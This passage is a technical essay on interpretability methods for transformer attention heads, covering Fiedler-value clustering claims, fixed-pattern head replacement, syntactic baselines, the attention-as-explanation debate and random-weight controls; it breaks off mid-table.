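The proof describes the limit, but a real calculation must stop after a finite number of rounds. The code in *Part 1* stops when no entry changes by more than a set tolerance, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. It names both settings but doesn't give their values, which matter a great deal for long texts.

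Late in the process, the only weights off the diagonal that still matter are those between neighbouring tokens. Let $a_i$ be the weight that token $i+1$ gives to token $i$. When these weights are small, one round changes $a_i$ by about $-a_i(2a_i - a_{i-1} - a_{i+1})$. After $k$ rounds on a text of $n$ tokens, this leads to

$$a_i \approx \frac{i(n-i)}{2k}.$$

For two tokens the formula gives $1/(2k)$, as in the example above. In the middle of a long text it gives $n^2/(8k)$. The approximation holds only once the weights are small, so $k$ must be well above $n^2/8$, which is about 25,000 rounds for a 450-token passage. A program that stops after a hundred rounds would be very close to the identity on two tokens but far from it on such a passage. The score therefore depends on the length of the text and the stopping rule as well as on the head.

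The code also raises any weight below $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-12}$ before it starts rescaling. The mask's zeros become tiny positive numbers, so the matrix is no longer exactly triangular and the limit is no longer exactly the identity. With two tokens the effect is negligible, since the final Fiedler value is about 0.000002. But with hundreds of tokens, the repeated rescaling magnifies the tiny numbers in the top right corner until they link the start of the text to its end, and a head with no preferences gets a Fiedler value of roughly 0.05.

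That is far below 0.3, so the head would still get the "cluster" label. But the value now depends on an arbitrary minimum weight, and raising that minimum to $10^{-6}$ would more than triple the value. The subtracted score is also the likelier explanation for the 0.000 in the untrained GPT-2 Large, because a raw score after complete normalisation would probably have been visibly above zero.

The code's call for the Laplacian matches a function in the Python library SciPy that ignores the weight each token gives itself. If the code uses that function, a two-token pattern always scores 2, even when the link between the tokens is very weak. The conclusion for long texts doesn't change, because as normalisation nears its limit under an exact mask, only a chain of neighbouring tokens remains. The chain's relative weights are the same for every head, and a long chain has a Fiedler value close to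 0.

### The July follow-up

In July 2026 the author published a follow-up. The author measured Fiedler values again, this time comparing trained models with random-weight models that had the same weight norms. Without matching norms, a trained model could differ from an untrained one just because its weights were larger.

The random GPT-2 Large had higher Fiedler values, averaged over heads, than the trained model, and they stayed roughly constant across layers. The trained model's values dropped in the early layers and then rose steadily. Trained ALBERT also had values well below those of its random counterpart, and they rose only when the trained model ran for more layers than in training.

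This is better evidence than anything in *Part 1*. Both versions of GPT-2 Large have the same mask, so the mask alone can't explain why the trained one scores lower. The gap also implies that normalisation did not erase the difference between the models, as it would have if it had run to completion under an exact mask. Training seems to make GPT-2's attention easier to divide into weakly connected parts, at least by this measure.

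The follow-up leaves the June claim suspended. It reports averages over heads, so it can't show which heads changed or whether all of them did. It also includes no results from the masked-BERT run and doesn't compare individual GPT-2 heads with the mask-only baseline.

The gap between the models could also come from the vectors the heads receive. In the random GPT-2 Large, about 75% of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in later layers. Nearly identical tokens have nearly identical keys, so even a head with large weights tends to give them similar attention scores. Its attention becomes more even, which raises its Fiedler value. Part of the random model's high score may therefore come from similar inputs rather than from its heads. Running a random head on the trained model's vectors would help to separate the two effects.

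Sinkhorn normalisation also complicates the result because it tends to remove attention sinks. Consider two heads that give the first token 90% and 10% of their attention and divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions. Complete normalisation makes them identical, because it forces the first token's column to sum to 1 like any other. GPT-2's heads often put most of their attention on the first token, so the score depends largely on where they send the small remainder. In the follow-up, from about layer 7 of the trained GPT-2 Large, tokens outside any cluster received almost 90% of the attention, although they made up only about half of the text. This probably reflects attention sinks, and the author suggests that a token at a fixed position may be responsible.

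### A low score doesn't have to mean clusters

Even without a mask, the Fiedler value can't distinguish clusters from a chain. A perfect previous-token head links each token to the one before it, forming a single line with no groups. Removing one link cuts that line in two, so its Fiedler value is very low, about 0.00002 for 450 tokens. The method in *Part 1* would therefore label GPT-2's head 4.11, a previous-token head, a "cluster" head.

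This weakens the result for ALBERT, which the author considered unaffected by the mask problem. A trained ALBERT head could score low because it has learned to attend to nearby words, without routing tokens into clusters.

*Part 1* does include a more direct test, which compares the Fiedler value in each layer with the number of clusters that a separate algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds in the token vectors. In models without a causal mask, the two were negatively correlated, so attention was more divided in layers with more clusters. This is some support for a connection, but many properties of a transformer change with depth, and two of them can correlate across layers without either depending on the other. A stronger test would check whether tokens attend more to members of their own cluster than to equally distant tokens outside it. The Fiedler value can't be used for this test because it doesn't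 take cluster membership into account.

The follow-up draws a broader conclusion from the lower values in trained models, proposing that attention learns which tokens to avoid rather than which to select. I don't think the measurement supports this, because a head can't reduce its attention to one token without increasing it to another. An induction head that gives most of its weight to one earlier token selects that token and ignores the rest in the same step.

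### Do untrained models cluster?

The author's position on whether training causes clustering changed over the summer. An early version of *Part 1* said that clustering didn't appear in an untrained model with the same architecture, and took this as evidence that networks learn to cluster. A revised version reported that untrained models cluster more than trained ones. The July follow-up kept the idea that the architecture drives tokens together and training counteracts this, but added results that make it unclear what clustering "more" means.

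| Measurement | Untrained or random models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of token pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9 | 100% in ALBERT by about layer 3; about 75% in GPT-2 Large | Near 0% in ALBERT-base at its normal depth; about 1% to 16% in GPT-2 Large and XL |
| Number of HDBSCAN clusters | Fewer, and more tightly packed | About 50 in every model |
| Share of tokens in a cluster, GPT-2 Large | Varies widely between layers and prompts | About half, within the random model's range |

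The random models cluster tokens more than the trained models do if clustering means that tokens become similar, but less if it means that tokens form many distinct groups. We would expect repeated averaging to make tokens similar, and in ALBERT this eventually leaves almost no distinct groups.

A claim about routing needs the second meaning. A head can't direct information to the right cluster if all the tokens have merged into one, so the strong "clustering" of untrained models is no evidence of a routing structure. The roughly 50 clusters in the trained models are a more promising place to look, although HDBSCAN's settings allowed clusters of as few as two tokens. *Part 1* found that many of the stable groups consisted of different words with related roles, not just repetitions of the same word. Neither post tests whether any particular GPT-2 head moves information within those groups.

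## Does the head choose its sources from the input, or apply a fixed pattern?

A perfect previous-token head moves information that induction heads need, but it always reads from the previous token, whatever the text contains. Many readers will assume that a head that "routes" information chooses its sources based on the text, because a router in a computer network reads the address on each packet to choose where to send it next.

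A summary score can fail to show whether a head chooses its sources from the input or applies a fixed pattern. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) defines the previous-token score as the share of a head's attention that falls on the position just before the current one. A score near 1 means that the head reads the previous token almost everywhere, so its pattern is fixed. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the head might give the previous token half of its attention in every row, or all of its attention in half of the rows. In the second case, something must determine which rows those are. In one Gemma 7B head it is the content, since the head reads the previous token only when that token is an apostrophe.

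### Replacing attention with fixed patterns

A more direct test is to fix a head's attention pattern and measure how much worse the model performs. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (September 2026) did this mainly in a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, the experimenters ran the model on 32 passages of 4,096 tokens and measured how much each head's pattern varied between passages. They gave the least variable heads fixed patterns, let the value vectors keep varying with the text, and resumed training.

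The experimenters built the fixed patterns in five ways.

- The post-softmax mean is the average of the head's attention patterns over the passages.
- The sharp mean averages the head's scores first and then applies softmax.
- The Gaussian sample draws each score at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance that the score had across passages, then applies softmax.
- The Dirichlet sample draws each row of weights at random from a distribution centred on the head's average row.
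- The structured-random control gives every position $j$ a random preference $\alpha_j$ and every distance $d$ a random preference $\rho_d$, and makes the weight on each visible token proportional to $\exp(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j})$.

The control randomly chooses which positions and distances the head attends to most, once, and then uses the same pattern for every text. It keeps a general form that suits many heads, in which certain positions and distances get more attention than others.

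The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fixing 36 heads at their post-softmax means raised perplexity by 0.66%, and the structured-random control raised it by about 0.77%. With 72 heads, the increases were 2.65% and a little over 3.2%. The mean did better than the control at every rate and training stage tested, so the content of the pattern matters somewhat. But a small increase is poor evidence that a head was already applying the pattern that replaced it, since a random pattern raises perplexity only slightly more.

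Separate runs with three random seeds added two more controls. One removed the same heads entirely. The other replaced the attention patterns of randomly chosen heads with mean patterns, using the same number of heads in each layer.

| Change halfway through training | Perplexity increase, 36 heads | Perplexity increase, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean patterns in the least variable heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
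| Least variable heads removed | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Mean patterns in random heads | 1.28% | 3.63% |

The choice of heads affected performance more than the choice of replacement. Removing the 36 least variable heads hurt performance only slightly more than fixing their attention patterns, so the small drop from fixing the patterns is due in large part to how well the model performs without these heads. However, the least variable heads only partly overlap with the least important ones. In a later experiment, the experimenters also ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to their output, and only 19 to 21 of the 36 lowest-ranked heads were among the 36 least variable.

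Fixed heads can still contribute to a task that requires selection. In that experiment, the experimenters trained the models further to recall values paired with earlier keys. The training texts had eight pairs each, and the test texts had 64. Models with 36 fixed heads answered 54% correctly, compared with 26% for ordinary models and 27% to 29% for models with 36 heads removed. In the models with fixed heads, the other heads presumably did the selecting.

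### Why a replaceable head may still depend on the text

Replacing the 36 heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, but replacing them at the end raised it by 8.2%. The first increase was small mainly because the model trained further after the replacement. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do without input-dependent attention in those heads, but it doesn't show that their attention was independent of the input before the replacement.

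Testing one head at a time can also underestimate the harm from replacing many heads' attention with fixed patterns. At the halfway point, replacing a single low-variance head's attention raised perplexity by 0.058% on average before any retraining. For 36 heads, that would add up to about 2%, but replacing all 36 together raised perplexity by 5.1%.

Replacing heads' attention with fixed patterns without retraining is a better test of claims about a finished model. When the study did this in Qwen3-4B, fixing 10% of the heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.4 percentage points, fixing 20% lowered it by 1.8, and fixing 30% by 4.8. A substantial minority of heads can therefore lose the ability to adapt their attention to the text with little effect on these tasks, though other tasks might depend on them more.

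In the 124-million-parameter model, the replaceable heads spread their attention broadly and were not mostly previous-token heads or attention sinks. About two thirds of them were in the first four of 12 layers. They gave 19% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers. The first token received 0.023%, below the mask-only baseline of 0.034% for the rows measured. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that heads with broad positional preferences in the first layer of the models it examined produce stable summaries of the surrounding text, which is a plausible function for the replaceable heads too.

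The selection method partly explains this profile. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $k$ tokens in each row, and reads from two completely different sets of tokens in two texts. The squared difference between the rows is $2/k$, which is 2 for a head that reads one token and 0.02 for a head that reads 100. A sharp head that changes its target in one text out of twenty would have an average squared difference of about 0.19, so it would score as more variable than a broad head that changes all its sources every time.

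The experimenters also tried ranking heads by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares each row with the head's average row as probability distributions. In Qwen3-4B, the median divergence was 0.58 nats for the heads with the lowest variance and 0.30 for the heads with the lowest divergence. Fixing 10% of the heads lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when they were chosen by divergence, compared with 0.4 points when they were chosen by variance. The heads whose attention depended least on the text were therefore not the safest to replace.

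In the 124-million-parameter model, the study's compact fixed patterns, which combine position and distance preferences, couldn't match the average attention of 26 of the 144 heads closely enough. This doesn't prove that those heads select by content, because it only describes the shape of their average attention. Among the other heads, the study found no sharp boundary between replaceable and irreplaceable ones. Performance degraded faster as more heads lost their input-dependent attention.

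### Positional baselines for grammar

Claims that a head tracks grammar need a different baseline, because grammatically related words are often close together. In a dependency parse, every word except one has a parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "the dog", the parent of "the" is "dog". A head that always attends to the next word would get this right without distinguishing "the" from any other word. A positional baseline measures how well such a rule does. For each grammatical relation, it finds the fixed offset that is most often correct, such as one word to the right, and always predicts the word at that offset.

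Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, applied this fixed-distance baseline to the 144 heads of BERT, which can read in both directions. They took the word that received the most attention as the head's guess and checked it against parses of Wall Street Journal articles. The best head for determiners such as "the" found the right noun 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the baseline 70.2%. BERT therefore had a head that could find a determiner's noun even when other words came in between, but the noun-modifier result is not evidence that a head did more than read the neighbouring word.

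In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) used both the positional baseline and an untrained control. They used a larger BERT with 384 heads and selected the best head for each relation in both the trained and the random-weight model.

| Relation | Trained BERT | Best fixed distance | Random-weight BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
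| Verb and object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Verb and subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |

For adjectives, the trained model scores 73 points higher than the random-weight model but only 5 points higher than the best fixed distance. Training clearly produced the attention pattern, but a head could get most of the score by always attending to an adjacent word. A small lead over the positional baseline may also be partly luck, because the trained model's score comes from the best of 384 heads and the baseline's from the best of only a few plausible distances. The random-weight model's score also comes from the best of 384 heads, so it benefits from luck in the same way.

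Neither study found a head that parses whole sentences. Over all relations, Clark and colleagues' best head found 34.5% of parents, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. But they found that attention in head 8-10 depended on the kind of word attending, which a fixed distance would not produce. Direct objects attended to their verbs, and words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator token, which seems to act as an attention sink.

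### The same score in causal models

The BERT method needs a change for models with a causal mask. In "the dog", "the" can't attend to "dog" because "dog" comes later. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, therefore ignored the direction of each link in the parse. For each word, they found the most-attended word at or before it, and counted a success if the parse linked the two. A head's score for a relation is the fraction of that relation's occurrences counted as successes.

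Their example sentence "He sat on the chair" shows how well a fixed pattern can do. Its parse has four links: "sat" with "He", "sat" with "chair", "chair" with "on", and "chair" with "the". A head that always reads the previous word gives these results:

1. "sat" reads "He", which is correct.
2. "on" reads "sat", which is not one of the four links.
3. "the" reads "on", which is not a link either.
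4. "chair" reads "the", which is correct.

In "He sat on the chair", the previous-token head finds two of the four links. No head could find more, because the test allows one guess per word and only "sat" and "chair" have a partner earlier in the sentence. A head that uses only word position can therefore get the highest possible score. Adding "old" distinguishes it from a head that connects nouns with their determiners. In "He sat on the old chair", the previous-token head attends from "chair" to "old", while the determiner head still attends from "chair" to "the".

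Sashida and colleagues were mainly interested in paths of two or more links. In the example, a two-link path connects "sat" to "on" through "chair". In GPT-2 XL, the best head for such verb-preposition paths found 71% of them, while the best head for the direct links between verbs and nouns like "chair" found only 41%. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. This could mean that some heads follow the longer path, but a previous-token head would also find it, because "sat" and "on" are neighbours.

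To check for this, Sashida and colleagues recalculated the scores without adjacent pairs. The best score for verb-preposition paths in GPT-2 XL fell to 57%, still well above the 41% for direct links, and paths also kept their advantage in the other two models. They concluded that the main patterns persist. That overstates the results for the other two common kinds of path, one involving words like "and" and the other prepositions after nouns. For these, paths beat direct links in all six comparisons with adjacent pairs included, but in only one without them. For prepositions after nouns in GPT-2 XL, the path score fell from 76% to 37%, below the 43% for direct links.

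Leaving out adjacent pairs controls for only one fixed distance. A head that always attends to the word two positions back could still do well on the remaining pairs, so a stricter baseline would use the best fixed distance for each relation.

They then tested whether the models use these attention patterns by flattening selected heads, which meant keeping the weight on the first token and spreading the rest evenly over the other visible tokens. Flattening the 10% of GPT-2 XL's heads that best matched verb-preposition paths lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on a grammar test and 25.2 points on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Both losses were larger than those from flattening random heads. The model evidently depends on these patterns, but that doesn't mean the heads select words by grammar. Flattening a previous-token head, which attends by position, should also lower accuracy, because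 induction heads rely on it.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain why a model gives a particular answer. The models in this dispute were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. The recurrent network read the text in both directions, and the attention layer then averaged the words' vectors before the final answer.

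In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention to certain words explains a prediction, moving that attention to other words should change the prediction. They shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when one word had received much of the attention. In a negative film review where the model attended to "waste", shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, and often found them.

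There were exceptions, such as recognising diabetes in hospital records, where shuffling the attention weights often changed the model's answer for patients who had the condition, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention mattered less on other tasks because the recurrent network had already mixed information from the whole text into each word's vector. Results from a simpler model that processed each word separately support this. On film reviews, its attention weights had a correlation of about 0.65 with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent model.

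In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that some of these tasks barely need attention. They trained the same models with attention weights fixed to be equal across all words. On two news classification tasks, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights can't show much about learned attention when a model does almost as well with equal weights. But on the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

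They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce those weights. They managed to train whole models that imitated the original predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied a lot between these models, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.

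In their most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter applied attention weights from other models to a simple network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. With weights from a model trained to attend differently, it scored only 0.503. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

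The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights need not be the only faithful explanation of a prediction, and Jain and Wallace's results don't show that the weights are arbitrary. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that on tasks with a single text, training with equal or random weights lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on average. Altering the weights hurt performance much more on tasks that compare two texts or generate a new one. Attention over a single text can work as a filter that treats a word the same way whatever the question. A fixed filter isn't enough for two texts, because which words are useful in one depends on the other.

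Shuffling a trained model's attention weights and training a model with equal attention weights test different things. If shuffling leaves the output unchanged, the token vectors may already contain much of the same information. Good performance after training with equal weights shows that the model can learn another solution. Neither result shows that the original head ignored the text.

### One head, three readings

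A case from a very small model shows how a head can respond to the text and still not do what its weights suggest. Panchal trained a transformer with 24 heads to predict Nietzsche's writing one character at a time, then looked for a head that copies what it reads. For each head, Panchal took the matrix that describes how attending to each character changes the prediction of every character, and calculated

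$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \operatorname{Re}(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the matrix's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of characters makes the same combination more likely, so a score near 1 suggests copying. One head scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35.

The head was an induction head, as it generally attended to the character that had followed the current character's previous appearance. When Panchal replaced "cat" with "dog" in a prompt, the attention moved from "a" to "o". The head copied quotation marks more strongly than any other character, which suggested that it might keep track of open quotations, but it did not generally attend to quotation marks that still needed closing.

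The head seemed to attend to the most recent opening bracket, whether or not that bracket still needed closing. Attending to an opening bracket made a closing bracket more likely, so Panchal tested whether the head selected unclosed brackets, using prompts such as "A (B (C) D", in which only the first bracket is still open. The head gave more attention to the second opening bracket, which was already closed.

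Only the copying interpretation held up. The tests used a handful of handwritten prompts, and in one of them the head attended to neither a matching quotation mark nor the character induction predicts, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, the change from "cat" to "dog" is good evidence that the head selects its sources based on the input. It selects them mainly by repetition, so it can't reliably close brackets, even though its output weights tend to do so.

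## What do untrained and shuffled-weight models show?

Untrained and shuffled-weight controls randomise the model instead of comparing a head with a simple rule. The trained model's result may differ from theirs for a trivial reason, such as the size of the weights, so it matters how the experimenter removes what the model learned.

This kind of test became well known through image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they couldn't explain what the network had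 learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training.

For some methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, so the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Rank correlation also stayed high when it ignored signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when it included them. Attention heatmaps can mislead in a similar way, because the causal mask gives trained and random heads the same triangular outline.

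Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. A language model trained on text with its words in random order would be a rough equivalent. Training it would take a lot of compute, but its weights would have grown in the process, unlike an untrained model's.

### Ways to remove what a model has learned

| Scheme | What it preserves | What it destroys |
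|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture, mask and the usual distribution of starting weights | Everything learned, including the size of the weights |
| The model's own step-0 checkpoint | The same, plus the exact weights from which this model started | Everything learned, including the size of the weights |
| Redrawing with matched norms | The mean and variance of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights, and any unusually large entries |
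| Permuting entries within a matrix | Every entry, including the unusually large ones | The arrangement of the weights |
| Randomising everything except the embeddings | Learned similarities between tokens | Everything learned in the layers |
| Replacing the embeddings with fresh noise at every token | All the trained layers | The identity of each token |

Fresh initialisation is the easiest scheme and often the weakest test, because untrained heads attend almost evenly and nearly any trained head will look selective beside them. The step-0 checkpoint has the same weakness, but it lets researchers compare a particular head before and after training. Freshly initialised heads do not correspond to particular trained heads, so a researcher who picks the best of 144 trained heads should compare it with the best of 144 random ones.

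*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) made "reset networks" to test algorithms that search for circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour. It permuted the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices, along with the biases of the multilayer perceptrons. This broke the model's behaviour but kept the average size of its activations. An algorithm that finds a circuit for a behaviour the network doesn't have will probably also report components that aren't part of the circuit in a working network.

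Anyone who copies this scheme should permute the entries of the queries and keys independently. If the same permutation $P$ is applied to both, then $(Pq)\cdot(Pk) = q\cdot k$, so the attention scores do not change in a model without rotary embeddings.

Shuffling the labels of heads can't show whether training produced a pattern, so it doesn't replace randomising their weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured how closely the sizes of two heads' outputs rise and fall together. The average strength of the correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in the same layer but different groups, and a permutation test ruled out chance. The test shows that the grouping matters, but not whether training is responsible. Untrained heads that share a value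 matrix would average nearly the same vectors, so their outputs should be strongly correlated before any learning.

### Shuffled weights tend to flatten attention

Permuting the entries of a matrix preserves their sizes but not their combined effect. Consider two matrices that each contain four ones and twelve zeros:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

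A matrix's top singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $B$ at most doubles the length of a vector, as when it turns $(1,1,0,0)$ into $(2,2,0,0)$, so its top singular value is 2. $I$ leaves every vector unchanged, so its top singular value is 1. The two matrices contain the same entries in different positions, so their entries have the same mean and variance.

Suppose each matrix is a head's combined query-key matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, and ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A token can attend to ten tokens, including itself. Its own vector and that of one earlier token are $(1,1,0,0)$, and the other eight vectors are zero. The two matching tokens each score 4 with $B$ and 2 with $I$, while the others score 0. After softmax, both heads favor the matching tokens, but the head with $B$ does so more sharply, giving them 93% of its attention in total, compared with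 65% for the head with $I$.

A random shuffle is unlikely to preserve a weight matrix's top singular value. For example, there are 1,820 ways to place four ones in an otherwise all-zero 4-by-4 matrix. The top singular value is 2 in 44 of these, 1 in 24, and between 1 and 2 in the rest.

The possible loss is larger in real models. GPT-2 small's query matrix for one head has 768 × 64 entries. If these are random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the top singular value is about $36\sigma$. If the matrix had the same variance but acted in only one direction, that value would be $222\sigma$. Trained matrices lie between these extremes, and training has often aligned the vectors that enter them with their strongest directions. Shuffling destroys both the extra strength in those directions and the alignment. It would also scatter the few columns of GPT-2's key matrices that help to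 produce its attention sink.

A gap between a trained head and its shuffled copy may reflect only a difference in how sharp their attention is, even when their norms match. The same problem affects the comparison between trained GPT-2 Large and its random counterpart, which has higher Fiedler values.

A better control would match sharpness directly. For each row of the shuffled head's pattern, multiply the scores $s_j$ by a positive number $\beta$ before applying softmax, and adjust $\beta$ until the row's entropy $H$ equals that of the trained head's row. The entropy changes with $\beta$ at the rate

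$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s),$$

where the variance of the scores is weighted by the current attention. Unless all the scores are equal, raising $\beta$ always lowers the entropy, so at most one value of $\beta$ fits. In the example, doubling the scores from $I$ makes the two patterns identical, which means that the whole difference was sharpness. For a real previous-token head, the sharpened copy should instead concentrate on the wrong tokens, and the gap in previous-token score should remain.

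A sharpened copy of the shuffled head is a more demanding comparison than the row-permutation null, which also preserves sharpness but assigns new targets separately in every row. A shuffled head still has queries and keys, so many rows may give high attention to the same token because its key is large. The sharpened copy can therefore reproduce the vertical stripes that often appear in attention patterns.

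In a deep random model, the token vectors can become so similar that matching the trained entropy would require an enormous $\beta$, which would magnify meaningless differences. Feeding the trained model's vectors to the shuffled head avoids this problem. Sharpness may also be part of what the head learned, so the unmatched comparison is worth reporting alongside the matched one.

### Random transformers can earn high interpretability scores

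The best-known recent test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's vectors in terms of many "latents", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept, and often ask a language model to describe what activates it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these descriptions depend on the transformer having learned anything in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints from training.

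1. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from different layers, using 100 million tokens of text.
2. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each one from examples of text that activated it.
3. The same Llama model then saw texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens really activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

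They did this for the trained models, their step-0 checkpoints, and copies with weights redrawn to match each matrix's mean and variance. Some of the redrawn copies kept the trained embeddings. As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the negative control was close to guessing. At the smallest model sizes, the random models scored worse relative to the trained ones. The autoencoders reconstructed vectors from random models about as well as those from trained models. On several measures, the redrawn models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the redrawn weights were similar in size to the trained weights.

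The negative control scored near chance even though it had trained weights. Models with random weights scored well as long as each token had a consistent vector. The score therefore seems to depend much more on token identity than on what the layers learned.

The latents fit this explanation. In the random models, a typical latent responded to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks", which is easy to describe. In the trained models, later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens but still had a consistent meaning. Heap and colleagues measured this range using the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent. The entropy rose with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones, so a different measurement on the same autoencoders did distinguish the two.

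We can conclude little about attention heads from this result, because the autoencoders read the vectors that pass between layers, and residual connections carry each token's own embedding into those vectors. A latent for "small" can work even if no head has moved any information. The experiment didn't measure attention patterns or the outputs of individual heads, so it isn't evidence that random heads resemble trained ones. Still, given this result, a high score for an automated description of a head would need to be compared with a random baseline before it counted as evidence of learning.

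Other interpretability scores do separate trained from untrained models, though not completely. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's raw vector entries. Trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 and a random version scored 0.61. The corresponding scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. Chance is 0.5, so the random models' margin over chance was about 37% to 53% of the trained models' margin. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings, which random layers pass along.

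Researchers can also randomise parts of the analysis tool instead of the transformer. This tests whether the tool's learned parts add anything, rather than whether the result depends on what the transformer learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. On a test that predicts concepts from five latents, these versions came within 3–8% of fully trained autoencoders.

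### Flexible methods can find an algorithm in a random network

Interventions can also succeed on an untrained model if the method has enough freedom, even though they seem safer than descriptions because they change the model's computation and check the result.

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied it to prompts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. They tested whether a Pythia model stores the result of the first step.

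1. An "alignment map" converts the model's middle-layer vectors into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the intermediate result.
2. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with their values from another prompt.
3. The map converts everything back, and the model finishes its computation. The test succeeds if the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

The experimenter has to train the map to produce the predicted answers. When Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the map, it reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Its accuracy was lower on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, than on their randomly initialised versions.

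A random network can pass as long as its vectors retain enough information to tell the prompts apart and, for each possible answer, some vector makes the network produce it. A flexible map can learn to connect the prompts' vectors to the vectors that produce the right answers. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the model. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a map that works on new inputs.

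Restricting the map makes the test somewhat more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete. An eight-layer map succeeded at every checkpoint, while maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. Someone who claims that a head's output represents a step in an algorithm should therefore fit the same kind of map to a random model and report the simplest map that still works.

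### Random attention weights can still support induction heads

An untrained control randomises a finished model. Other studies randomise part of a model before training and keep that part fixed while the rest learns. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared a standard transformer with two such models. One had frozen random query and key matrices. The other, MixiT, replaced attention with a random mixing matrix that stayed the same for every text.

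| Task | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
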